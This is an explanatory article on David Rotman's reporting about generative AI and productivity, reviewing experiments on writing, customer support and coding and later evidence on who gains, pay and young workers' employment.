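# David Rotman's reporting on early evidence of productivity gains from generative AI

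## Who is David Rotman, and what did he report about AI and productivity?

David Rotman is a science and business journalist and editor at large of the magazine MIT Technology Review. In three articles from 2023 and 2024, he wrote about how generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images on request, might affect jobs and economic growth. Early experiments had found that people did certain kinds of work faster and better with such a system. Rotman took those findings seriously, but he kept asking whether the economy as a whole would grow faster, which the experiments could not settle.

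Before 1998, Rotman was managing senior editor at Chemical Week in New York, according to an older MIT Technology Review biography. He then joined MIT Technology Review to cover nanotechnology and was its editor from 2005 to 2018, according to the magazine's current biography. His author page gives his main interest as the intersection of chemistry, materials science, energy, manufacturing and economics. That background shows in his writing about growth, where he tends to ask what software does for a battery maker or a hospital as well as for a software company. In December 2025, he debated AI's effect on the job market with the Financial Times columnist Richard Waters for *The State of AI* (2025), a series by the two publications.

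### The slowdown, and why one percentage point matters

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or sometimes per worker. A bakery that turns out $400 of bread in ten hours of work has a labour productivity of $40 an hour. That number can rise because the baker buys a bigger oven, which is more capital, or because someone finds a better way to use the old one. Economists try to tell these apart. They take the growth of output, subtract what extra labour and extra capital can explain, and call the remainder total factor productivity (TFP), which they usually credit to better technology and methods. Roughly:

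growth of labour productivity ≈ growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour worked)

The figures in Rotman's articles are for labour productivity, not total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose capital earns a third of all income and capital per hour worked grows by 1.5% a year. That accounts for half a percentage point of labour productivity growth. TFP growth is whatever remains, including any measurement errors. The difference matters for AI because a company can raise output per hour by buying a lot of computing equipment, which may not raise TFP much.

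Rotman set out his view of the slowdown in productivity growth at length in MIT Technology Review's *Dear Silicon Valley* (2016), well before ChatGPT. He took his main figures from Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago. US productivity had grown by 2.8% a year in the decade before 2005, helped by computers and the internet, but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015.

The gap becomes large as it compounds. If a worker produces $100 of output an hour, 20 years of growth at 1.3% a year would raise that to about $129 (100 × 1.013²⁰). Growth one percentage point faster would raise it to about $158 (100 × 1.023²⁰), or some 22% more. Syverson calculated that the slowdown had cost the US $2.7 trillion of yearly output by 2015, or roughly $8,400 per person.

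Rotman wrote that no one really knew why growth had slowed. One possibility is that the great inventions are behind us. Two months earlier, in *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016), he had written about the best-known proponent of that view, the Northwestern University economist Robert J. Gordon. Gordon describes a "special century" of growth between 1870 and 1970 and traces it to breakthroughs such as the electric light and the internal-combustion engine. He calls progress since then "simultaneously dazzling and disappointing". Another possibility is that the statistics miss the value of free services such as YouTube. Rotman allowed that they might, but thought the missing value was far too small to explain the slowdown.

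He found it more plausible that companies in the largest parts of the economy, such as health care, manufacturing and transportation, were struggling to use digital technology to make real changes in how they worked. On this account, diffusion, the economists' term for the spread of a technology across firms and sectors, had stalled. Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT and one of the economists more enthusiastic about automation, told him that progress had been "disappointingly difficult" because the changes a company has to make are slow and expensive.

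The best evidence for this in the article comes from Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. Mandel divided the economy into physical industries, including manufacturing and health care, and digital ones, including finance and business services. By his estimate, the physical industries made up 80% of the economy but made only 35% of the investment in information technology, and their productivity grew 0.9% a year, compared with 2.8% in the digital industries.

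Digital industries make up a fifth of the economy. Weighted by size, their 2.8% productivity growth and the 0.9% growth elsewhere average about 1.3%, which is Syverson's figure for the whole country. If the digital industries doubled their rate to 5.6%, the national rate would rise only to about 1.8%, still a full point below the boom years. This estimate is rough because it holds the size of each sector fixed and assumes that the two economists measured similar periods. Still, it shows why Rotman was unimpressed by rapid progress within the technology industry.

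David Autor, an MIT economist, gave Rotman another reason for doubt, which was that some bottlenecks are physical. Cheaper computing does not store energy, and a Tesla full of processors still needs a heavy, expensive battery. Rotman agreed that digital technology alone would not revive the economy soon, and he worried that the US was losing the companies and manufacturing skill that a revival would also need. His evidence for this loss is thinner. He relied partly on his magazine's annual list of innovative companies, which included fewer energy and materials firms in 2016 than in 2010, but such a list reflects its editors' taste as well as the state of industry. Mandel's finding that US employment of chemists and materials scientists had fallen is better support.

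Rotman left open the possibility that advanced AI would eventually raise productivity growth. Mandel thought growth could speed up again once companies learned to apply the new tools, and Syverson said he could "imagine a second wave".

### March 2023: two outcomes and a choice

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *ChatGPT is about to revolutionize the economy*, published on 25 March 2023, Rotman described the "gold rush" that followed, with app developers, start-ups and some of the world's largest corporations trying to make money from it. He wrote that executives saw a clear opportunity, but that the technology's effect on workers and the economy as a whole was "far less obvious".

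He set that uncertainty against the same economic background as in 2016. Productivity growth had been "dismal" since around 2005 in the US and most other advanced economies, with the UK "a particular basket case", and wages had stagnated as a result. The growth that did occur had come mostly from a few sectors, such as information services, and in the US from a few cities, namely San Jose, San Francisco, Seattle and Boston. So he asked whether ChatGPT would worsen income and wealth inequality or might reduce it, and whether it could give productivity the boost it needed.

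The answer to one of those questions doesn't determine the answer to the other. A tool could raise output per hour substantially while most of the extra income went to the owners of a few companies. It could also narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers but barely change national productivity figures.

In the hopeful outcome, generative AI helps less skilled workers. Rotman cited as evidence a working paper by two MIT economists, dated two weeks before his article. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reported that ChatGPT helped the weaker writers most. If that pattern held across many jobs, AI would work against a trend that had troubled economists for decades, in which computers mainly rewarded people who were already educated and well paid.

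The gloomy outcome begins with what developers choose to build. According to FAUN.dev's summary of the article, pursuing human-like abilities could lead to machines that replace people, drive down wages and deepen inequality. Brynjolfsson had made this argument in a 2022 essay and called the danger the "Turing Trap", after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Workers have little bargaining power when a machine can replace them by copying what they do, but they tend to become more valuable when they use a machine that does something no person could.

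According to FAUN.dev's summary, generative AI would also add trillions of dollars to US growth within a decade. One extra percentage point of growth a year compounds to a little over 10% after ten years. In a US economy of about $26 trillion, roughly its size when Rotman wrote, that is about $2.7 trillion a year by the end of the decade. Adding trillions would therefore mean something like recovering most of the productivity growth lost since 2005, which is a large claim compared with the evidence from an experiment on writing tasks.

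The rest of the article's title is "We need to decide what that looks like", and this is Rotman's main point. The same language model can draft letters for a clerk to check or let an employer do without the clerk, and the software doesn't determine which happens. A single company may not have much choice, though. If replacing the clerk is cheaper, a firm that keeps the clerk may lose business to one that doesn't. In that case, the "we" who decide would have to include governments and unions as well as managers and engineers.

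### January 2024: Compton's distinction

By the following winter, public worry had shifted from growth to jobs. Rotman responded in *People are worried that AI will take everyone's jobs. We've been here before* (27 January 2024) by revisiting the magazine's December 1938 issue. US unemployment was around 20% at the time, and new machinery was changing factories and farms. In that issue, Karl T. Compton, then president of MIT, wrote about what he called the "Bogey of Technological Unemployment".

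Compton concluded that technological unemployment was "a myth" for industry as a whole. New technology had created entire industries, and by lowering the cost of production it had brought goods within reach of many more buyers. But he thought technological unemployment could be "a very serious social problem" for some workers and places, such as a town whose mill has had to close or workers whose craft a newer method has made obsolete.

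Lower costs do not always lead to more jobs. Suppose a machine halves the labour needed to make a radio, and the maker halves the price. The factory keeps all its workers only if customers buy twice as many radios. Otherwise some workers lose their jobs, and the economy makes up the loss only if customers spend the money they save on other goods. Even then, the new jobs may be in another state and require different skills. Compton could therefore be right about the total number of jobs even if the mill town were ruined. In his day, automatic switching was eliminating the job of local telephone operator, one of the most common for young American women.

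Under the headline, Rotman writes that Compton is "still right" that technical progress does not mean fewer jobs. But by the time Barack Obama warned about automation in his farewell speech of January 2017, Rotman thought it clear that Compton's optimism needed rethinking. Industrial robots had destroyed many well-paid factory jobs in places like the Rust Belt, the old manufacturing region of the Midwest and Northeast. The two views are consistent if the rethinking concerns the people harmed by technical progress. Compton knew there were such people, but the later history suggests that their losses can be larger and last longer than a reader in 1938 might have supposed.

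Rotman was more skeptical of the idea that work is about to end. In late 2023 Elon Musk had told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI would be a "magic genie" and that a time would come when no one needed a job. Compton had also wondered whether machines would be genii that supplied every human want. Rotman advised setting aside talk of genies and monsters and applying economics instead.

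That advice is sound, but it does not fully answer Musk. Compton's argument rests on what happened when machines took over some tasks and left people plenty of others. New industries create jobs only if they contain work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. They contained such work in 1938 and still did when Rotman wrote, but history alone cannot guarantee that they will with a technology that might learn the new tasks as fast as the old ones.

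If machines were replacing human work on a large scale, the same output would take far fewer hours, and output per hour would be rising fast. But productivity growth had been weak for most of the period since 2005. Rotman had lamented this weakness, but it was also a reason to doubt that mass replacement had begun.

In August 2024, Rotman returned to the subject of growth in *How to fine-tune AI for prosperity*. By then, economists had more studies of AI at work to argue over. He warned that even large gains on particular tasks don't necessarily make the whole economy grow faster.

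## What did the studies he cited find, and who gained most?

Rotman's evidence that generative AI makes people more productive came mainly from early studies of writing, customer support and coding. In the writing and support studies, weaker workers gained more than stronger ones, but apparently for different reasons. The weaker writers mostly handed in what ChatGPT wrote, while the weaker support agents seem to have learned something from their tool.

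### Writing with ChatGPT

Noy and Zhang ran their experiment online between 27 January and 21 February 2023, using GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals from six occupations: marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each person did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, which were meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Participants earned $10, plus up to $14 more for good work.

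Between the two tasks, a random half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, received some guidance on it and could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the texts from 1 to 7, with three graders per text, without knowing which group the writer was in. The graders agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.44 between two graders of the same text, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

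On the second task, people who weren't offered ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. Those who were offered it took 11 minutes (40%) less, and their grades were 18% higher, at about 4.5 rather than 3.8. The effect of using ChatGPT is probably larger, because a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it and 10% to 20% of the other group did.

Cutting the time a task takes by 40% raises speed by more than 40%. Someone who needs 16 minutes instead of 27 can do about 1.7 tasks in the time one used to take, so output per hour rises by almost 70%. In *Generative AI for Economic Research*, a review for other economists, Korinek (2024) describes the writers as "40 percent faster", which understates the gain.

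To see who gained most, Noy and Zhang measured each person's skill by their grade on the first task, done before anyone was offered ChatGPT. In the group without ChatGPT, each extra point on the first task went with an extra 0.41 points on the second. In the ChatGPT group, it went with only 0.14 extra points. Two writers whose first texts were three points apart would be expected to differ by about 1.2 points on the second without ChatGPT, and by about 0.4 with it. By this measure, the gap shrank by around two-thirds.

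Only the gap in quality shrank, though. People with low first grades gained one or two points and saved about ten minutes. People with high first grades kept their grades but still gained a good deal from ChatGPT, because they also saved about ten minutes.

The way people used ChatGPT explains much of this. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. People who edited for longer did not get higher grades, and the group's texts scored no better than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers had slipped in for grading. So the results of weak and strong writers moved closer together largely because both were handing in ChatGPT's prose. The experiment gives no reason to think that the weaker writers became better at writing, though that may not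 matter to an employer who just needs a good press release.

Noy and Zhang also looked at whether ChatGPT especially helps people who have good ideas but struggle to put them in writing. They found no clear evidence that people whose writing was poor relative to their other skills gained more than others.

### The version Rotman read in March 2023

The 40% and 18% figures come from the version Noy and Zhang published in the journal Science on 14 July 2023, more than three months after Rotman's article. He drew on their working paper of 10 March, which covered 444 participants and gave its main results in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out results are. The time taken fell by 0.8 standard deviations and quality rose by 0.4. If grades follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.4 would move an average text ahead of about 65% of those written without help.

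In the working paper, the gap between weaker and stronger writers was already narrower with ChatGPT. Each extra point on the first task was associated with 0.49 of a point more on the second for people without ChatGPT and 0.25 for people with it. Rotman was therefore fair to the evidence on quality when he reported that ChatGPT helped the weaker writers most, and the later version of the paper supports this somewhat more strongly.

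In their working paper, however, Noy and Zhang wrote that ChatGPT mostly replaced effort rather than adding to people's skills, which might reduce demand for workers and benefit the owners of capital at their expense. In the later Science version, they wrote that it was "not obvious" whether the result pointed to workers being displaced or becoming more productive. Rotman used the experiment to illustrate his hopeful outcome, but it fits his gloomy one about as well.

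Participants' use of ChatGPT after the experiment is some evidence that it was useful in real jobs. Two weeks later, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the other group. After two months the figures were 42% and 27%. But users rated it lower in their jobs (3.66 out of 5) than in the experiment (4.4). About a third of the people who weren't using it said it was no use to them, mostly because it had no information about their own customers and products.

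One of the main limitations Noy and Zhang list is that their experiment's tasks did not require "context-specific knowledge or precise factual accuracy". A short prompt was also enough to describe the tasks. The researchers expected the direct gains in the real economy to be "somewhat lower". Noy told MIT News that people at work would have to spend time checking facts and writing prompts. Zhang added that the effects on wages and employment depend on many other things, for which their paper had no evidence.

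### Customer support with an AI assistant

The study Rotman quoted in August 2024, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed about 5,000 agents on the job over many months. They answered technical questions by chat for a Fortune 500 software company. The customers were small American businesses, and most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Sessions averaged 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

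The assistant used GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. It suggested replies during the chat and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and could use, edit or ignore them. The company introduced it mainly in autumn 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT came out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured productivity as the number of customer issues an agent resolved per hour. Simply comparing agents who had the tool with those who didn't could be misleading, because the two groups might differ in other ways. The researchers could avoid this problem because the company introduced the tool gradually. Agents on the same team got it in different months because each needed a three-hour training session, only two people could teach it, and the company's contract limited the number of users. The share of the average team with the tool rose from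 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021.

The researchers could then compare the change in an agent's results after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents without it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent goes from resolving 2.0 issues an hour to 2.5 after getting the tool, while colleagues without it go from 2.0 to 2.2. The tool's estimated effect is 0.3 issues an hour, which is the agent's gain of 0.5 minus the colleagues' gain of 0.2. The method assumes that both would have improved at the same pace if nobody had received the tool.

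The estimated gain depends heavily on the comparison used. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour, nearly 50% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it. But the agents who got the tool were already resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it. When the researchers adjusted only for date and location, the estimated effect was 24%. When they compared agents with their own past results and allowed for growing experience, it fell to 15%, or 0.30 issues an hour.

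Managers chose who trained first and may have favoured agents who were about to improve. To try to avoid this bias, the researchers used the date when an agent's team, office or employer first adopted the tool, rather than the agent's own date. The estimate rose to 0.55 issues an hour, so favouritism doesn't seem to explain the gain. A small pilot in August 2020, which gave the tool to about half of some 50 agents at random, also suggested a gain. It is weaker evidence than a standard randomised trial because the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group and had to compare against all the other agents without the tool.

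The gain came from speed. Chats became almost four minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. On average, customer satisfaction and the share of issues resolved barely changed.

### Rotman's figures and the best agents

Rotman reported an average productivity gain of 14%, and a gain of 35% for inexperienced and low-skilled workers. Both figures match *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which had issued the study as a working paper. They also match *The Economics of Generative AI*, by two of the researchers, Brynjolfsson and Li (2024). The figures changed only slightly in the version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025, after Rotman's article.

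| Version | Average gain in issues resolved per hour | Weaker or newer agents | Strongest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, as revised in November 2023 | 14% | 34% for novice and low-skilled agents | Minimal effect |
| Brynjolfsson and Li, April 2024 | 14% | Up to 35% in the lowest fifth | Negligible gain, some small falls in quality |
| Journal version, 2025 | 15% | 30% for less-skilled and newer agents, 36% for the lowest fifth by skill | No significant change, small falls in quality |

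Rotman quoted the study accurately, but a reader could miss that gains as large as 35% went to about the bottom fifth of agents, not to everyone below average.

In an invented example, a new agent resolves 1.4 issues an hour and a veteran resolves 2.8. With the tool, the newcomer improves by 36%, to about 1.9, and the veteran stays at 2.8. The gap falls from 1.4 issues an hour to 0.9, so the veteran now does about one and a half times as much as the newcomer instead of twice as much. Their combined output rises by 12%.

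The tool may have slightly harmed the work of the most skilled agents. Among the top fifth by skill, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found small but statistically significant falls in the share of issues resolved and in customer satisfaction. They suggest that the tool's advice may distract strong agents, or tempt them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also reported drawbacks for top performers, because AI disrupted the way they worked.

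### Why the weaker agents gained more

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that new agents gained more than top agents because of how the tool was trained. Its developer used past conversations labelled by outcome, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Good agents have habits that are hard to put in a manual, such as asking more questions before offering a fix. A model can learn these habits from examples and suggest replies based on them to new agents. Top agents learn little from the same suggestions because they resemble what top agents already do.

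The progress of new agents fits this account. All of them began by resolving around 1.8 issues an hour. Those who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. The agents with the tool may, however, have been relying on it rather than learning from it.

Outages help show whether agents learned from the software or merely copied its suggestions. It sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, and agents had to work without it. If they had only been copying, they should have slowed to their old pace. Agents who had used the tool for only a month roughly did, but after three months of use, agents handled chats faster during outages than they had before getting the tool. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning, but not among those who had often ignored them. This is the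 study's best evidence that agents learned, but outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. The estimates also cover only the length of chats, not whether the agent solved the problem.

The researchers also measured how similar weak and strong agents' messages were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The score rose from 0.55 without the tool to 0.61 with it, and weak agents changed their wording more than strong ones did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this only suggestive, because agents' wording could also change if customers asked different questions.

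The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening chats about them by 14%, compared with about 10% for payroll and account access, the most common topics. Even new agents know how to reset a password, but they have had little practice with less familiar problems, and the model's training data may include enough examples of those to help.

This suggests more generally that the skill gap narrowed because workers gain most where the tool is better than they are. The writing experiment fits this explanation, since ChatGPT could improve a weak writer's text but not a strong writer's. The gap may therefore not narrow in every kind of work, and later studies of other work have found different patterns.

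Luck could produce a similar pattern. An agent who has a bad month looks weak and will probably do better the next month, with or without a new tool, while one who has a good month looks strong and will probably do worse. But if luck explained the whole pattern, the strongest agents should have got worse at resolving issues after the tool arrived, and the researchers saw no strong sign of this.

Top agents followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, although they gained little from doing so. If they stop working out their own replies, the developer will have fewer good examples for training later versions. The researchers found no decline in the tool's usefulness over the months they studied.

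The researchers say their results come from one tool at one firm in a single occupation, where the product and the questions were fairly stable. They had no data on wages, overall demand for labour or the skills of the people the firm hired. Managers thought some agents may have earned larger bonuses, but firms commonly raise their targets when too many people meet them. The researchers calculated roughly that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours. Whether that would mean fewer jobs depends partly on whether customers ask for more help once the service improves.

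### "Twice as fast"

Rotman also wrote that software engineers "could code twice as fast" with the help of AI. His source was probably *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, a February 2023 paper by Peng and colleagues about an experiment with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the participants all had to write an HTTP server (a program that answers requests for web pages) in JavaScript, and engineers with Copilot finished "twice as quickly" as those without it.

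Rotman's wording gets the speed right but makes the result sound broader than it was. Besides writing new code, engineers decide what to build, read other people's code and find out why something has broken. If an engineer spends two hours of an eight-hour day writing new code, doubling the speed of that part saves one hour, enough time for about 14% more work in a day.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that problems at work are likely to be "broader and less predictable" than those in laboratory studies such as the coding and writing experiments. Output per hour rose by about 100% for the single coding task, almost 70% for the short writing task and 15% for support agents doing their ordinary jobs. These figures are only loosely comparable because the tools and the work differed, but the 15% gain, the smallest of the three, is the only one measured in a real workplace.

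## Has the finding that less-skilled workers gain most held up?

The finding has mostly held up in experiments where everyone does the same well-defined task. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review updated to March 2026, found that less experienced or less skilled workers usually gained most, with "notable exceptions". Many of the exceptions involve work where people must judge whether the AI's answer is good. In software, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review from November, reports that junior developers appear to benefit more, while studies of senior developers have conflicting results.

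Gains in output have not clearly led to higher pay or more jobs. In the US, employment of young people has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI.

### Where the gap narrowed

Noy and Zhang's writers had all been to college, and the support agents had all passed one firm's hiring process. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested a more varied group in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* In late 2025 they gave 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Participants had to work out the cause from several sources and write a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

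Without the assistant, people who had completed more than half of a degree outscored those with less education by 0.548 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more educated group did better than about 71% of the less educated group. With the assistant, the gap shrank to 0.139 standard deviations. Both groups improved a lot, the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.834.

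Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored slightly higher (0.171 standard deviations) than those who hadn't, but 0.200 standard deviations lower than more educated users. Heavy users of the assistant did well on the main task even if they put in little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked on the problem themselves.

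An earlier experiment tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Imas recounts that, on tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. Cruces and colleagues report that consultants who had started in the weaker half improved by about 43%, and those in the stronger half by 17%. But on a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI did 19 percentage points worse than those without it, apparently because they trusted answers that sounded confident but were wrong.

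*Generative AI in Action* also studied customer service, in a large randomised trial at Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 agents an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution at the start of a chat. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year. Among the fifth with the lowest past customer ratings, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and shortened chats by 5.9%. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and slightly more customers came back with the same problem.

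The direction of these effects is probably more reliable than their size, since ratings across all agents rose by only 0.04 points. The top agents used the assistant in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the weakest agents, so overreliance doesn't seem to have hurt them. The researchers think the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once, because top agents who used it took longer to reply in the later stages. Even these top agents were fairly new, so the result may not apply to veterans.

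### Where it widened or stayed open

The clearest contrary result comes from Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 small-business owners for five months. A randomly chosen group could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. The researchers detected no average effect on revenues or profits. In the version published in Management Science, however, owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Changes of that size would widen the gap between a shop earning $100 a week and one earning $200 from $100 to $140.

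Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief by Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal (2026), reports that the weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions that harmed their particular business.

In a British experiment, ChatGPT in most cases narrowed performance gaps within occupations, but not between people with different levels of education. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, recruited 1,041 working-age adults and encouraged about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT on three short tasks: improving a rude email, assessing two arguments about a universal basic income, and answering questions on a difficult text. ChatGPT raised average grades on all three, but older workers gained less than younger ones.

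This doesn't necessarily contradict the Argentine result. Cruces and colleagues point out that education made no difference to unaided performance on the British tasks. If so, there was no education gap for ChatGPT to close. The age result is harder to dismiss. A 55-year-old may know the job far better than a 25-year-old and still benefit less from ChatGPT, so "less experienced" can mean new to the work or new to AI.

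METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied people at the top of the skill range. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it. As Imas notes, they had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The trial had no novices, so it couldn't show whether novices would have gained more. The result fits the idea that a tool adds little for people who already have better knowledge of the work than it can provide.

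That finding of a slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that program on their own. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. They also probably understate the speedup, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

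Other research on programmers conflicts over who gains. Imas describes three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with nearly 5,000 developers in total. Developers given an AI tool completed 26% more units of work, and junior developers gained most. But in *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) traced AI-written code in developers' public contributions and found gains among experienced developers and no significant benefit for those early in their careers. The trials are better evidence of what happens when a company gives everyone the same tool, while Daniotti and colleagues' study is closer to what happens when people decide for themselves whether and how to use one. However, experienced developers who take up AI may also differ from the rest in other ways.

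### What decides whether the gap narrows

Whether less-skilled workers gain most depends largely on which part of the job the AI does. In the invented example below, an expert writes reports twice as fast as a novice, partly by drafting faster but mostly by spotting mistakes much more quickly.

| | Novice: drafting + checking | Expert: drafting + checking | Expert's speed relative to novice |
|---|---|---|---|
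| No AI | 6 + 4 = 10 hours | 4 + 1 = 5 hours | 2 times |
| AI speeds up drafting | 1 + 4 = 5 hours | 1 + 1 = 2 hours | 2.5 times |
| AI speeds up both | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 hours | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 hours | Equal |

In the second row, the novice saves more hours than the expert but still falls further behind, because checking now takes up most of the job. If the expert's advantage had been in drafting, the same tool would have closed the gap. As AI improves, the gap could widen for a while and then narrow. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers in which such reversals can happen, depending on whether people who are good at one task are also good at the others.

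The AI assistant could produce advice for any of the Kenyan business owners, but it couldn't identify which advice suited each owner's shop. Workers in the writing and customer-support studies could more easily recognise an acceptable answer, and the AI could supply most of it.

The effect isn't limited to easy tasks. The British participants gained most on the hardest task, answering questions with right answers about a difficult text, where ChatGPT raised grades by 1.4 points out of 5. It added only 0.4 points on the more open-ended assessment of two arguments, where Haslberger and colleagues found that grades became more spread out relative to the average.

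Skill at using AI may also be partly separate from skill at the job. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject. The ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them predicted who gained from AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this ability gained little or did worse. Giving participants maps of the main concepts made their results more even, which suggests that an employer could narrow the gap by building some of the checking into the way people work.

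In the third row of the table, the novice and the expert are equally fast because the AI does nearly everything, so the employer may not need both of them.

### Pay and young workers' jobs

Workers who produce more don't necessarily earn more. Imas describes a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. In firms that provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers found no effect on earnings, hours or wages and could rule out effects larger than 2%. The effect on pay may differ elsewhere. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) links exposure to AI with higher wages for less educated workers, and the gain shrinks as education rises.

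The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from US payroll records. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both groups had started at 100, they would have ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

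The full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), traces the 19% shortfall in these young workers' employment mainly to reduced hiring, so the figure does not mean that employers dismissed a fifth of them. Young workers in exposed jobs were leaving them less often than before, and base pay had changed little.

Whether AI caused the gap is still in dispute. Iscenko and Curto Millet called that diagnosis "flawed" in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. Mahoney and colleagues cite it as one of two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out that November. Remote work may also have contributed, since new recruits learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish data, workplaces that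 encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer early-career workers than others.

Brynjolfsson replied that the industries most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, are the least exposed to AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'It's not going away'*). The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. The timing is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI caused the first drop in hiring, but a weaker reason to doubt its role since 2024, when far more firms were using much better models.

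Education is a more serious difficulty, because exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have had a bad few years for other reasons. Before any adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. Allowing for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have been hurting graduates, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college. The three economists accept both readings and do not present their figures as proof that AI caused the gap.

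### How a tool can help novices and still cut their hiring

Customer service is one of the occupations where young people's employment fell notably, although the early study of customer support found that new agents gained most from AI. Brynjolfsson co-wrote both that study and the paper reporting the fall in employment, and their results are compatible.

The more a tool helps novices, the fewer of them a firm needs, unless better service brings in more customers. But each novice also produces more for the same wage, so a firm might hire novices in place of expensive veterans.

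That second force depends on novices still having the work to do. The experiments compare novices with and without AI, but an employer can also compare a novice with a senior colleague who has AI, or with the AI alone. If AI cuts the time a junior analyst needs to summarise a set of documents from a day to three hours, an experiment would record a large gain. But if a senior analyst can get the same summary from the AI and check it in 20 minutes, the firm has little reason to give the job to a junior. It can then recruit fewer people without dismissing anyone, which mostly hurts people looking for a first job.

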